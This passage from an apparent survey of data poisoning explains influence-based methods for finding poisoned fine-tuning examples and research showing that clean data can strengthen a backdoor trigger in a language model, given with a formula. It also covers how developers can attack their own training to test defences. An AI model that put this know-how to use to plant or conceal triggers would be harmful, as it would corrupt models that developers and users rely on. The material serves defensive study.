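The derivative that guides a poisoner can also help a defender find the poisons. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) tested this on models fine-tuned to summarize documents. The poisoned examples paired ordinary documents with summaries that reversed the sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a social bias. The method used a quick approximation to the inverse Hessian to estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents, then ranked the examples by the size of the effect.

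The top 20% of the ranking contained 87–89% of the poisons, and the top 10% contained 71–73%. A random ranking would have put 20% and 10% of the poisons there. Even so, most of the top-ranked examples can still be clean. If 5% of the data is poisoned and the top 20% of the ranking holds 88% of the poisons, more than three-quarters of that top 20% is clean.

Thota and Nilizadeh therefore checked the listed examples for signs of the four kinds of poison, which brought precision to 85–92%. They then trained the model to do worse on the flagged examples, to undo their effect. This removed the poisoned behavior in 85% of cases on average, and in 78–82% when the attackers adapted to the defense. The check works only if the defender knows what kind of harm to look for. Thota and Nilizadeh made the poisons by editing summaries, without any gradient, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking would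 find gradient-crafted poisons.

Panda and colleagues ran a similar test on slanted opinions. They added 50 subtly slanted instructions about one topic to a set of instructions for fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and ranked the examples by their influence on ten questions about that topic. For one topic, their method ranked over 60% of the poisons in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, an established method that averages gradient similarity over training.

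Averages can miss a poison, as they did with a short story about a politician's childhood that ended on a faintly negative note. LESS gave the story a near-zero score of 0.04 because its gradient looked ordinary at most points in training. But the gradient strongly matched the test questions at a few points, and Panda and colleagues' method, which compares whole distributions, scored the story 2.64 and ranked it in the most influential tenth.

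Even so, a defender who deleted the top fifth would lose about a fifth of the clean data and could miss up to 20 of the 50 poisons, which may be enough for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the data, in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining. Rosser and Lee found that deleting the examples an attribution method identifies often barely changes a model's behavior.

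To rank examples by influence, a defender also has to choose what to measure their influence on. Panda and colleagues asked about the topic they had poisoned, but a defender checking a dataset before release doesn't know which image or topic an attacker chose. The defender can instead rank examples by their influence on their own loss. Mislabeled examples stand out in this ranking, because a model can learn a wrong label only from the example itself. On a set of digits with 20% of the labels wrong, Panda and colleagues found more of the errors this way than with influence functions, but no more than with TracIn, an older method that compares gradients. Clean-label poisons have correct labels, so this ranking would probably miss many of them.

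The defender is in a better position after an incident, when the misclassified image or strange answer is known. The defender could then compute an exact metagradient for that one output and use it to rank the whole training set by influence on it. This requires replaying the training run, so a developer who wants this option has to keep the data order, the seed and the code, but doesn't have to release them.

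### Clean data can strengthen a poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data strengthened a poison's effect, contrary to what many defenders assume. The researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German.

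The model was then fine-tuned on the same 5,000 poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. The fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. The extra training steps did not explain the change, because training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

| Experiment | Poisoned behavior without added clean data | With it |
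|--|--|--|
| German answers after training on number lists | 0% | 72% |
| 19th-century persona after training on outdated bird names | At most 10% | 72% |
| Misaligned answers after training on cheated tasks | 7% | 16% |
| Marked digits misread as 7 by a small image classifier | 10% | 61% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Each combines the task (writing number lists) with the trigger (the name), so the examples don't determine which one predicts German. Regularization favors the task because it is the larger feature. The test questions don't involve number lists, so the German output doesn't appear. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task as the cause.

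They put this into a regression model in which the fraction of the behavior that appears is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly regularization resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added.

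The formula also predicts that unrelated data won't help the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The effect needs a trigger, a minimum number of poisons and some clean data similar to them. With very few poisons, adding clean data eventually weakened the backdoor, once an average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, fine-tuned on poisoned data they had made themselves, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

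Training a model on a suspicious dataset alone is an unreliable check, because the model may come out clean even if the same data would plant a backdoor when mixed with the developer's other data. Poisons that have little effect without the clean data are also a problem for attribution methods that add up a separate score for each example. A metagradient attack would account for the interaction between the poisons and the clean data, because the attacker differentiates through training on the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues propose removing features that identify a dataset's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data, but they haven't tested this.

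### Attacking one's own training

A developer can run the poisoning attack on their own model before anyone else does. They have the data, recipe and compute that an outsider lacks, so the test assumes a very strong attacker. For a small classifier, the developer can estimate, for example, how much accuracy the model would lose if an attacker supplied 2.5% of its training data. They can then see whether a filter or a smaller share of outside data reduces the drop in accuracy.

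A test attack that damages the model is more informative than one that fails. Muñoz-González and colleagues described an attacker with perfect knowledge as an upper bound on the damage, but gradient methods search only some of the possible attacks and can miss stronger ones. A developer who had tried only Gradient Canceling in Engstrom and colleagues' setup would have thought the model safe, although metagradients did more than ten times as much damage with the same budget. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage and a certificate gives an upper bound, and for deep networks the gap between them is still wide.

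The test also has to include the defense. The filters Koh and colleagues studied looked excellent until the attacks were designed to evade them. For a metagradient attack, this means differentiating through the filter or clipping step along with the rest of training, or through a smooth approximation of that step. Testing a large language model's whole training run is out of reach, but a developer could test the fine-tuning stage, where outside data is often a larger share of the total.

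### Data owners

Owners of text and images can use poisons to protect their work. In *Winter Soldier*, a dataset's owner plants a secret in the data to show later that a model was trained on it. A developer can remove the poison by accident, because a routine quality filter may discard text that doesn't read like ordinary writing. A poison that read more naturally would be more likely to get through the filter, but it would also be more useful to an attacker.

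Photographs raise a different problem, because their owner may want a model to learn nothing useful from them. MetaPoison's self-concealment scheme is a step toward this, but it required altering every training image of the class. So a person who alters only new photographs would still have to deal with the unaltered ones that others have already collected.
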